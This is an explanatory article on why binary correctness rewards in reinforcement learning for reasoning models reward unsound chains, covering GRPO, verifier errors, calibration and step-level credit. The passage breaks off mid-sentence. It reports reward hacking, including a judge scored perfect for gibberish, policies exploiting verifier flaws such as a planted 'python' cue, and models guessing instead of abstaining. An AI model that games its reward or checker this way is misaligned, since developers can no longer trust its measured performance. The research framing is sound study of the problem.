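# Binary correctness rewards for multi-step reasoning: why they fail and how rewards for reasoning quality are designed

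## How models are trained on right and wrong answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given a mathematics problem, a modern model usually writes out its working before the answer, sometimes using thousands of tokens. This working is called its chain of thought, or chain for short. Models that developers have trained to do this at length are called reasoning models. In much of that training, developers have the model attempt problems, check whether each final answer is right, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. The check usually produces a binary correctness reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

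The reward is 1 whenever the final answer matches the reference answer, whether the chain of reasoning is sound or unsound. A chain is sound if its steps validly lead to the answer, and unsound if a step that matters to the argument is wrong, missing or unjustified.

A correct answer can come from an unsound method. For example, a pupil reducing 16/64 can strike out both sixes and get 1/4, which is right. MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists the only four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators for which this trick works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. On 13/34 it also gives 1/4, which is wrong. A teacher who sees only the final answer for 16/64 gives the same mark to a pupil who cancelled digits and one who divided the top and bottom by 16. In model training, a false positive is a correct answer that comes from unsound reasoning but earns the same reward as one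 that comes from sound reasoning.

### From question to reward

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and changes to score better. The model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, including both the chain of reasoning and the answer. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether the attempt is correct. In the simplest case, it is a few lines of code. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training problems automatically, describes the basic loop. In each round, the trainer draws a question, the policy produces several candidate solutions, the verifier returns 1 or 0 for each, and an update to the model's parameters makes the rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely.

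This procedure is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained on roughly 30,000 prompts, consisting of grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, competition problems from the MATH dataset, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. For the word problems, the verifier compared the final number in the response with the stored answer. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%.

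Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20. The model lists the primes, adds them up and formats its answer, 77, in a box so that it is easy to find. A search pattern then extracts the 77 "regardless of how the model arrived at it", and the reward is 1. Correct code can be written in many ways, so the verifier runs the program on a few inputs and checks the outputs instead. Lambert's example is a Fibonacci function tested at positions 0, 1 and 10. If all three outputs are right, the reward is 1.

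Even checking the final answer takes some care. When the Tülu team looked for MATH answers in three different ways instead of one fixed format, scores sometimes rose by as much as 10 points because the stricter method had marked right answers wrong. A binary reward can therefore reject correct answers as well as reward bad reasoning. A better extraction rule fixes only the first problem, and would still reward the pupil who gets the right answer by cancelling digits.

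### Why the binary reward became standard

For this kind of problem, RLVR displaced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which one people would prefer, and the policy learns from that model's scores. Developers still use RLHF to train for qualities such as helpfulness, for which no answer key exists. Where there is a key, a programmed check removes the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey of the field.

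Grading needs to be quick because training produces so many attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek that did most to popularise the method, describes a run of 10,400 training steps with 512 rollouts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long for most of the run, and twice that towards the end. No team of people could read them all, but a program can easily compare their boxed answers with a list of correct ones.

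This kind of verifier also gives a policy in training little to exploit. Learned judges are easier to exploit. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a training run in which a language model graded math solutions and the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly but ended in "dhdhdhdh", a string unlike anything the judge had seen, which it rated as certainly correct. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but performance on what it was meant to measure does not. DeepSeek's researchers saw enough reward hacking in large-scale training that they used no learned reward model for reasoning tasks, either to score answers or to score steps. The Tülu team tried adding a reward model's scores to the answer check and found that the check worked better alone.

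DeepSeek also left the chain alone because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit a model, and that a model free to reason in any way that produced right answers might find better ones. Apart from a formatting reward for putting the reasoning between the proper tags, they rewarded only correctness. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished model, R1, went through more stages of training, but the cost was modest. Sebastian Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, cites DeepSeek's estimate of $294,000 for training it on top of an existing model. Other developers followed quickly. In a review of the year quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025), Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" in making a language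 model.

### Eight attempts at one fraction

What a reward of 1 or 0 does to a model depends on the algorithm that turns it into an update. The commonest in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from DeepSeek, introduced. (The rewards in that paper still came from a learned model; the R1 team replaced it with rules.) Its central quantity is the advantage, a measure of how much better than average an attempt did. The older algorithm PPO, for Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second large network to estimate what "average" would be. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same question and uses the group itself. If rollout *i* has reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

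$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64, R1 groups of 16. The advantage then multiplies the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the rollout's tokens more likely. As Lambert explains, a positive multiplier makes those tokens likelier in future and a negative one makes them rarer. Real implementations also cap the size of each change and penalise drift from a reference model.

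Suppose the policy is asked to reduce 16/64 and produces eight rollouts. Two divide the top and bottom by 16 and answer 1/4. A third also answers 1/4, but gets there by crossing out the sixes, which is not a valid method. A fourth correctly divides by 16 to get 1 over 4, but writes 4/1 as its final answer. The remaining four use faulty reasoning and reach wrong answers. One of them, for example, subtracts 10 from the top and bottom and reduces 6/54 to 1/9.

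| Rollouts | Chain | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Sound | Correct | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | Unsound: cancels the sixes | Correct | 1 | +1.29 |
| 4 | Sound until the last line | Wrong | 0 | −0.77 |
| 5 to 8 | Unsound throughout | Wrong | 0 | −0.77 |

Three of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct rollout gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The chain that reached the right answer by cancelling digits gets the same +1.29 as the two sound ones, so a third of the group's positive normalized reward reinforces cancelling digits. The near miss, one line away from a perfect solution, gets the same −0.77 as the chain that subtracted tens.

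A flawed chain that reaches the correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rare. If the digit-canceller had been the only one of the eight to reach 1/4, its advantage would have been +2.65, about twice as much. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to the division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all answers in the group are right or nearly all are wrong. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division, but this would weaken the signal from hard questions that a model has only just begun to solve, which may be the ones most worth learning from. If all eight rollouts had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, the model would have learned nothing from the group, however much the eight chains differed in quality.

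The formula gives one advantage per rollout, but the update acts on tokens, so GRPO simply assigns each token its rollout's advantage. *FIPO* (2026), which proposes a replacement, describes this as uniform credit to every step, regardless of what the step contributed to the outcome. In the example, the line "divide top and bottom by 16" gets +1.29 in the first two rollouts and −0.77 in the fourth, though it is equally correct each time.

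### When luck becomes a habit

One group of eight is a greatly simplified picture of training, which runs over thousands of questions. The sound method keeps working on other fractions. The digit trick gives a wrong answer on 13/34 and on nearly every other fraction to which a model might apply it, so chains that use it there receive negative advantages. Averaged over enough varied questions, training should favour the sound method, and there is a proof that answer rewards favour sound chains under certain conditions.

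The result then depends heavily on the training questions. If the training set contained only 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, cancelling the shared digit would earn full reward every time, and the reward would not favour division. Cancelling would then be a shortcut, a cue or habit that produces correct answers in training without the reasoning the task is meant to require. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard account of shortcuts well before reasoning models existed. It defines them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions, and it suggests that the tendency to learn them may be common to learning systems in general, including animals and students. A shortcut can arise without any flaw in the verifier, which is right to accept all four answers in this example.

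With code, shortcuts are harder to distinguish from reward hacking. A program that returns 0, 1 and 55 for inputs 0, 1 and 10, and nothing sensible otherwise, passes all three of the Fibonacci tests above. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats such solutions, which pass verification but are not correct, as the only way RLVR can fail. That may be nearly right for code, since the program being tested is also what the user wants. When the reasoning chain matters too, this view misses cases like the fraction example, where the verifier works perfectly but the chain is worthless.

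### Two separate faults

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and the binary correctness reward is the most common kind. The alternative is a process reward, which depends on the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first comprehensive comparison of training on the two kinds of feedback for a natural-language task. They also measured false positives directly, by having human annotators look for wrong steps in GSM8K solutions that had reached the right answer. The researchers were interested in these errors because an answer key can be used to discard solutions with wrong answers, but not solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps.

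In one of their setups, a model with 70 billion parameters started from five worked examples and generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained it further on the solutions with correct final answers. In another, they trained the same base model to imitate solutions written by people. The two models gave wrong final answers on 23.5% and 22.3% of problems, respectively. Among solutions with correct answers, annotators found a faulty step in 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model and 11.4% of those from the imitation-trained model. These rates are noisy, and the first ranges from 7.9% if both annotators had to flag an error to 31.7% if only one did, while the second ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%. The starting point also matters, because further training the imitation-trained model on answers gave a rate of 12.1%, close to its original rate. The comparison shows that models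 with similar final-answer error rates can differ in how often their reasoning is correct.

Besides rewarding unsound chains, the binary reward does not indicate which step mattered. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment, and it arises even when no chain in the group reaches the right answer by luck. Karpathy described learning from a single final number in this way as "sucking supervision through a straw". A long chain that ends in a correct and properly argued answer may still contain several wrong turns that the model later abandoned, and training reinforces each of them as much as the step that solved the problem.

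Whether a reward for each step would solve both problems depends on what it measures. A step's value is how much it changes the chance of a correct final answer. A method that could calculate this exactly would rate cancelling the sixes in 16/64 very highly, because the answer 1/4 is almost certain once they are gone. But the step is not valid, because it doesn't follow from what precedes it. A grader that checked only validity would also miss something, since it would accept a chain that lists true facts about the number 64 without ever reducing the fraction.

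## When rewarding the answer favours sound reasoning, and when it does not

When an answer is hard to guess, a model that finds it usually does so through sound reasoning. A reward for correct answers therefore goes to sound chains of reasoning more often than to unsound ones, even though only the answer is scored. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this observation into a theorem about GRPO. The theorem depends on a condition that some common training tasks violate or come close to violating.

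### A theorem about averages

For a given question, let *p* be the share of the policy's chains that are sound. A sound chain leads to the correct answer with probability α, which can be below 1 because a model may reason well and then slip, like the rollout that worked out 1 over 4 and wrote 4/1. An unsound chain leads to the correct answer with probability β, which is above 0 because of luck and tricks such as cancelling digits.

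Since the reward is 1 or 0, sound chains earn α on average and unsound chains earn β. The average over all rollouts is

$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

In a large group, the mean reward that GRPO subtracts is close to μ, and the standard deviation that it divides by is close to σ = √(μ(1−μ)), as for any quantity that is 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise. A sound chain's expected advantage is then (α − μ)/σ, and an unsound chain's is (β − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

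$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{unsound}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If α is greater than β, the first expression is positive and the second is negative, so on average the update makes sound chains more likely and unsound ones less likely. Wen and colleagues call this condition logical coherence. They expect it to hold for most language models because pretraining on huge amounts of text gives a model a strong tendency to draw the right conclusion from a good argument. The group must also be large enough for stable averages and contain both right and wrong answers.

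The table applies the formula to three invented questions. In each, 30% of the policy's chains are sound.

| Question | α | β | Advantage, sound chains | Advantage, unsound chains | Share of correct answers with a sound chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open numerical answer | 0.90 | 0.05 | +1.29 | −0.55 | 89% |
| Yes or no | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.45 | −0.19 | 39% |
| Reliable shortcut available | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.27 | +0.11 | 26% |

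With an open numerical answer, unsound reasoning rarely reaches the right result, so the reward separates sound from unsound chains well. On a yes/no question, a random guess is right half the time, and a few surface cues could raise an unsound chain's accuracy to 60%. The advantage of sound reasoning is then about a third of what it is with an open numerical answer. In the last row, the model's own reasoning is less reliable than the shortcut, so training favours the shortcut even though every rewarded answer is correct. The four fractions on which cancelling digits works would be an extreme case, with β equal to 1 for any chain that cancels. Wen and colleagues accept that the condition can fail in this way, when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers.

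The factor 1 − *p* means that sound chains are reinforced most strongly when they are rare. If α is 1 and β is 0, a sound chain's expected advantage is √((1−*p*)/*p*), or nearly 10 when one chain in a hundred is sound. But the policy has to produce a sound chain first, and a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1, has about a 15% chance of containing at least one. The other 85% of groups contain only wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from them.

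### What happens to lucky chains

The advantage for unsound chains is negative only on average. In the open numerical case, one unsound chain in twenty reaches the correct answer by chance and gets an advantage of +1.51, like any other correct chain, while the other nineteen get −0.66. Training therefore discourages the unsound chains that fail and encourages those that succeed, which can raise β.

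Wen and colleagues expected β to fall as training weeded out spurious associations, which would widen the gap between α and β and speed up learning. Their proof does not establish this, and much depends on whether it holds. Suppose that each update multiplies the probability of every correct attempt by the same factor, and that nothing the model learns on one question carries over to another. The probabilities of sound and unsound chains with correct answers then grow at the same rate, so their ratio never changes. Once the model always answers correctly, the share of sound chains equals their initial share among correct answers, shown in the last column of the table. The share of sound chains rises from 30% to 89% in the open numerical case, but only to 39% in the yes/no case, and with the shortcut it drops to 26%. The first two results agree with the theorem, since *p* rises. In the yes/no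 case, however, *p* stops rising while most chains are still unsound, because α and β have both reached 1.

Real training can do better than this because the same parameters must handle every question, and a trick such as cancelling digits fails on most of them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that learn from their own majority answer instead of an answer key. Many of those labels are wrong, but the errors push the parameters in different directions on different questions and largely cancel out across a batch. Errors that share a direction do harm. By the same logic, the effects of arithmetic slips that happen to give the right answer should mostly cancel out, while those of a habit such as choosing the longer option would build up. In that study, errors still accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would over the nine training steps measured,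 so the cancelling was not perfect.

Wen and colleagues' training results support the same conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and used another model to judge whether each chain was correct. Among rollouts with correct answers, the share with a correct chain rose slowly but steadily from the first steps, which could not happen if each question were learned in isolation. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On harder questions, too, correct answers increased faster than the proportion of those answers that had correct chains.

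Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) also found bad reasoning behind correct answers in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*. They conducted a blind audit of 100 mathematics problems that four small models had all answered correctly, and found spurious reasoning in 32% of cases for the model trained with ordinary GRPO. The rate was 18% for a model that earned an extra reward when the reasoning in a correct rollout agreed with that in others.

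In some tasks, answer-only training made the reasoning worse, and on classification tasks the explanation can collapse altogether. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) describes a model that interprets images of tumour tissue through a series of intermediate quantities. After initial supervised training, GRPO with an answer reward raised the model's accuracy from 78.8% to 80.0%, but the share of intermediate quantities it got right fell to 37.2%. Adding a reward for the process raised accuracy to 84.5%. *RightDiff* (2026) is closer to the yes/no case, since its models choose the better of two responses. Training on the verdict alone left accuracy level or slightly higher, at 75.1%, but the models cited less of the evidence that human annotators had agreed on, and the rate of correct verdicts with spurious reasons rose to 22.5%.

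### Does training add reasoning ability?

A reward can favour a sound chain only if the policy produces one. Researchers have therefore long disputed whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts gives the right answer.

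Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points when each had 128 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models used reasoning paths the base models could already sample, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the trained models could solve. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found the same crossover with GRPO in a comparison extended to 256 attempts.

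For Wen and colleagues, the flaw is in the measure. Give a base model enough attempts and some unsound chains will end in the right answer. The risk is easy to see on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. So they introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if the chain and the answer are both correct. If *D* of *G* sampled attempts meet that standard,

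$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

The fraction is the chance that *K* attempts drawn from the *G* include no success. Ordinary pass@k uses the same formula, with the number of correct answers in place of *D*. Of the eight attempts at 16/64 in the earlier example, three reached the right answer, two of them through sound reasoning. For *K* = 2, pass@k is therefore 64% and CoT-Pass@K is 46%.

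Wen and colleagues could not check thousands of long chains by hand, so they used a model with 8 billion parameters as the judge, ran it several times on each chain, and confirmed some of its verdicts themselves. DAPO-Qwen-32B scored higher than its base model on CoT-Pass@K at every *K* up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because the exam came out after the base model's training data ended, which rules out memorised answers. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's many physics problems and free-form answers, since the training data had been mathematics with whole-number answers.

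Yue and colleagues also worried about lucky guesses, so they read chains by hand. They chose the hardest GSM8K word problems that a model could solve, those on which fewer than 5% of its attempts were correct. The base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. They also tested code, where passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too.

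Neither check is conclusive. One covered only six AIME problems. The other used an automated judge and covered far more, but the judge is fallible, and Wen and colleagues required a chain to be complete as well as accurate. A base model that skips steps could fail that standard without having made a mistake, and Yue and colleagues left one problem out of their count for this reason. The two findings are also more compatible than they appear in the papers, because a model can be capable of a sound chain and still produce one very rarely. Both teams found that training makes correct solutions more frequent, which matters more for choosing a reward than whether the base model could have found them in a thousand attempts.

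More recently, *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) examined which errors training removes by dividing a model's errors into four layers: those that disappear when it samples less randomly, those that a majority vote over many samples would fix, those where the correct answer appears but is not the most common, and those where it never appears. Almost all the errors that GRPO removed came from the first two layers. The fourth layer did not change and the third grew, which means that training made the most frequent answer more frequent even when it was wrong.

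Fan traces this to the objective itself. Let *q*(*a*) be the probability that the model gives answer *a*. The expected 0/1 reward is simply the probability of the correct answer *a*\*, which can be rewritten as

$$q(a^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The bracket is a version of the Brier score, a standard way to grade probabilistic forecasts. The last sum is the chance that two samples from the model give the same answer, right or wrong, so half the objective improves whenever the model's answers become more alike. Fan's layers classify answers rather than reasoning chains, so they do not show how many of the lost minority answers had sound reasoning. They do reveal a limit of the theorem, which covers the effect of a question's own rollouts but not of updates from other questions.

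*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests why the results conflict. In its experiments, the model's internal representations barely changed from the base model's, and most of the improvement came on easy problems. Learning hard problems extended what the model could solve, but also made it forget some easy ones. This forgetting hid the gain in heavily trained domains, while pass@k could rise in other domains, where the model forgot little. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise found that training changed a model's outputs without changing how it represents arithmetic errors internally. However, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites work in which prolonged training kept the trained model ahead of the base model. Overall, published training recipes seem mostly to make existing abilities more reliable, but these experiments rarely involve models above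 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the far larger runs at leading companies.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

The theorem takes for granted that the verifier recognises a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of what happens when it does not. Suppose a verifier accepts a fraction ρ<sup>+</sup> of wrong answers and rejects a fraction ρ<sup>−</sup> of correct ones. (The literature calls these the verifier's false positive and false negative rates.) A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ<sup>−</sup> on average, and a wrong answer earns ρ<sup>+</sup>. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so only the difference between the two matters:

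$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

If a checker's errors are random, they multiply the training signal by *J*, which is 1 minus the share of correct answers it rejects and the share of wrong answers it accepts. This is exact for a version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean reward. Dividing by the standard deviation introduces another factor. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its *J* was about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its *J* was about 0.50.

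The theorem about sound chains is the same formula. As a test for soundness, a perfect answer check accepts unsound chains at rate β and rejects sound ones at rate 1 − α, so the formula gives 1 − β − (1 − α) = α − β. If the verifier also makes random errors about the answers, the gap between sound and unsound chains shrinks to *J*(α − β). In the yes/no example, a verifier with a *J* of 0.50 would cut the gap from 0.30 to 0.15. Random errors weaken the preference for sound chains but reverse it only if *J* is negative.

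Models can learn from a surprisingly weak signal. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes *J* equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, although the formula predicts slow learning at worst.

Real verifiers also make systematic errors. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers to mathematics problems without changing their meaning and ran them through four widely used verifiers. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one common configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, so adding a full stop could cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Policies can adapt to this kind of error. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier rejected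 answers in English and the policy switched to Chinese.

Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous if the policy can learn to trigger the mistake. One of Xin's four checkers accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, because it allowed an error of one part in ten thousand. That does limited harm, since a model must get very close to the right answer to benefit. A cue that works on every question can do more harm. In a controlled arithmetic task in the survey, researchers planted a flaw that made the verifier accept wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. An error rate measured before training is a poor guide to this risk, because the policy may hardly ever use the cue until it is rewarded for doing so.

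The formula at *J* = 0 is also hard to reconcile with a result from entirely random rewards, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gain did not carry over to other model families and largely vanished on AIME 2025. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some suspect that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first 60% of their text. A higher score for a Qwen model on an older benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the model learned anything from its reward, and 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

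### Guessing

Even with a perfect verifier, 0/1 scoring gives a model no reason to admit that it does not know the answer. A guess with probability *c* of being right has an expected reward of *c*, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever *c* is above 0. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, three guess correctly, three guess wrongly and two abstain. The correct guesses get an advantage of +1.29, and the abstentions get −0.77, the same as the wrong guesses. If wrong answers scored −1 and abstentions still scored 0, guessing would be worthwhile only when *c* was above one half.

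Whether guessing becomes a habit also depends on the model's training on other questions. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) analyses when GRPO trains a model to bluff, using tasks such as deciding whether a program contains a bug. The same parameters produce the verdict "buggy" whether it is right or wrong, so an update on a correct program also shifts the model's verdicts on buggy ones.

In 2025 Damani and colleagues proposed a calibration reward, which has the model state its confidence along with its answer and deducts a penalty when the two do not match. If *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

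$$R = r - (s - r)^2$$

If a model makes a guess that has a 10% chance of being right and states 90% confidence, its expected reward is −0.63. If it states 10% confidence, its expected reward is +0.01. For any answer, the model maximises its expected reward by stating the true probability *c* that the answer is correct, which earns *c*² on average. Since *c*² is never negative, guessing with accurately stated confidence still earns at least as much as abstaining for a reward of 0, but overstating confidence in the guess now lowers the expected reward.

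## Giving credit to single steps

A calibration reward is still one number for a whole chain, and GRPO applies it equally to every token. In 1961, Marvin Minsky asked "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many turns. Most answers estimate how much each step raised the chance of success. These estimates can make training much faster, but they do not test whether the step was valid.

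### Groups without a signal

Fan's team trained a small model on two standard tests for agents: ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In the first round of training, all eight rollouts failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and on 14 of 16 WebShop tasks. The rollouts in each of these groups of eight all received the same reward, so they gave GRPO no signal about how to do the task. The same happens later in training with questions that the model always answers correctly.

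One solution is to reward partial success. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model repairs the annotations that let a proof checker verify a program. The reward also counted the individual proof obligations that each attempt satisfied, and the share of repairs the checker accepted rose from 3.1% at the start to 68.8%. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar gain in simulated persuasion. After 60 training steps, 21.7% of conversations ended in full acceptance under outcome rewards alone, compared with 52.5% when each turn also earned a reward. Doubling the weight of the turn rewards lowered the figure to 25.0%.

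Binary rewards also treat near misses as complete failures, such as the rollout that worked out 1 over 4 but wrote 4/1. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how closely existing rewards track the validity of the reasoning. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempt school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming tasks several times each. A solver or a test run checked each final answer, and human raters, helped by arithmetic checkers and code execution, scored the validity of the steps from 0 to 1. The researchers then scored the same attempts with GRPO's outcome reward and two process reward models (PRMs), trained models that score each step. All three rewards correlated much more strongly with the correctness of the final answer than with the validity of the steps. They gave near misses about the same low scores as hopeless attempts, and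 they scored lucky guesses about as high as sound solutions.

This is true of the outcome reward by construction. The result for the PRMs is more surprising, because one of the two was trained on human labels of whether each step was valid. Scoring every step separately does not guarantee that the scores reflect the reasoning.

### How much an outcome can teach about a step

Theorists have tried to work out how much a learner loses when it sees only the outcome of a chain, and their results can seem to disagree. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed collection of *n* finished chains, each *H* steps long. Every step earns a hidden reward, and the data record only the total. Their method looks for a rule that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, and then uses that rule in place of the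 missing step labels. If the learner uses it to predict the average total of some policy, the error is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate rules, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and *C* measures how well the data cover what the policy does. *C* is the largest ratio, across all situations and steps, of how often the policy takes a step to how often the policy that produced the data takes it.

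For example, suppose a task is a row of 20 forks and the data come from random turns. A policy that always turns correctly makes each correct turn twice as often as the data do, so *C* is 2. But it follows the complete correct path about a million times as often as the data do. Outcome labels were usually thought to be weak because of this much larger ratio. Jia and colleagues prove that a small *C* is enough to make outcome labels as informative as step labels, up to a factor that grows polynomially with *H*.

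*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) derives that factor. If coverage is held constant, a learner with outcome labels needs on the order of *H*⁴/ε² chains to come within ε of the best policy's total reward, compared with a known minimum of *H*³/ε² with step labels. The difference is a factor of *H*, the chain length, so a learner with outcome labels needs about 50 times as many chains when each has 50 steps. The hardest case in the proof is a simple row of forks like the one above, so the extra chains are needed purely because *H* rewards are combined into one number.

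Both results assume that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards. But one wrong step can invalidate a proof, so Ren and Xie also study outcomes that are the product of the step rewards, each 1 or 0. A random walker then succeeds only by taking all 20 correct turns. Every other walk earns 0, which doesn't show which turn was wrong. To come within 1/8 of the best policy's success rate, any method may need at least 2<sup>*H*−2</sup> chains. That is about 260,000 chains for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40, even though *C* is still 2.

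Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies a different obstacle, which is that later steps can hide the effect of an early one. A model may repair an early mistake, or spoil a good start. Let Δ² be the statistical distance between the situations that a good and a bad version of step *t* lead to, and let η be the largest share of that distance that can survive each later step. To tell from outcomes whether the step was good or bad, with a total error rate of at most ε, the learner needs at least

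$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

chains. This number grows exponentially with the distance from the step to the end. With a million chains and Δ² = 0.1, a learner can judge steps up to about 110 from the end if η is 0.9, but only about 32 if η is 0.7. Sampling more rollouts of the same question helps less than one might hope. If the outcomes of any two have a correlation of 0.1, no number of them is worth more than ten independent ones.

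These theorems are compatible because they assume different conditions. The guarantee from Jia and colleagues is polynomial only while *C* stays small, but in Emadi's setting *C* grows exponentially with chain length. Ren and Xie keep *C* small in their exponential case but replace the sum with a product, so fitting step rewards to a total no longer works.

Real reasoning lies between these cases. A model can recover from a wrong step, so its chance of a correct answer is not a strict product. Coverage is a bigger problem, because the situation a language model faces at each step is normally the whole text so far, and two chains that diverge never share the same text again. Covering every situation then means covering every complete chain, so *C* can be extremely large even for short problems. The guarantee is useful only if a learner can treat differently worded chains with the same content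 as the same situation, as Emadi's model does.

Emadi's bound also separates a step's effect on accuracy from its effect on the soundness of the argument. If chains succeed equally often after a good and a bad early step, a learner that cannot tell the two steps apart loses little accuracy, but the difference may still determine whether the argument is sound.

### Counting successful continuations

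The most direct way to estimate what a step contributes is to stop a chain partway, have the policy finish it many times, and count the correct answers. Let *V*(*c*) be the probability that the policy reaches the correct answer from the partial chain *c*. The value of the next step *s* is

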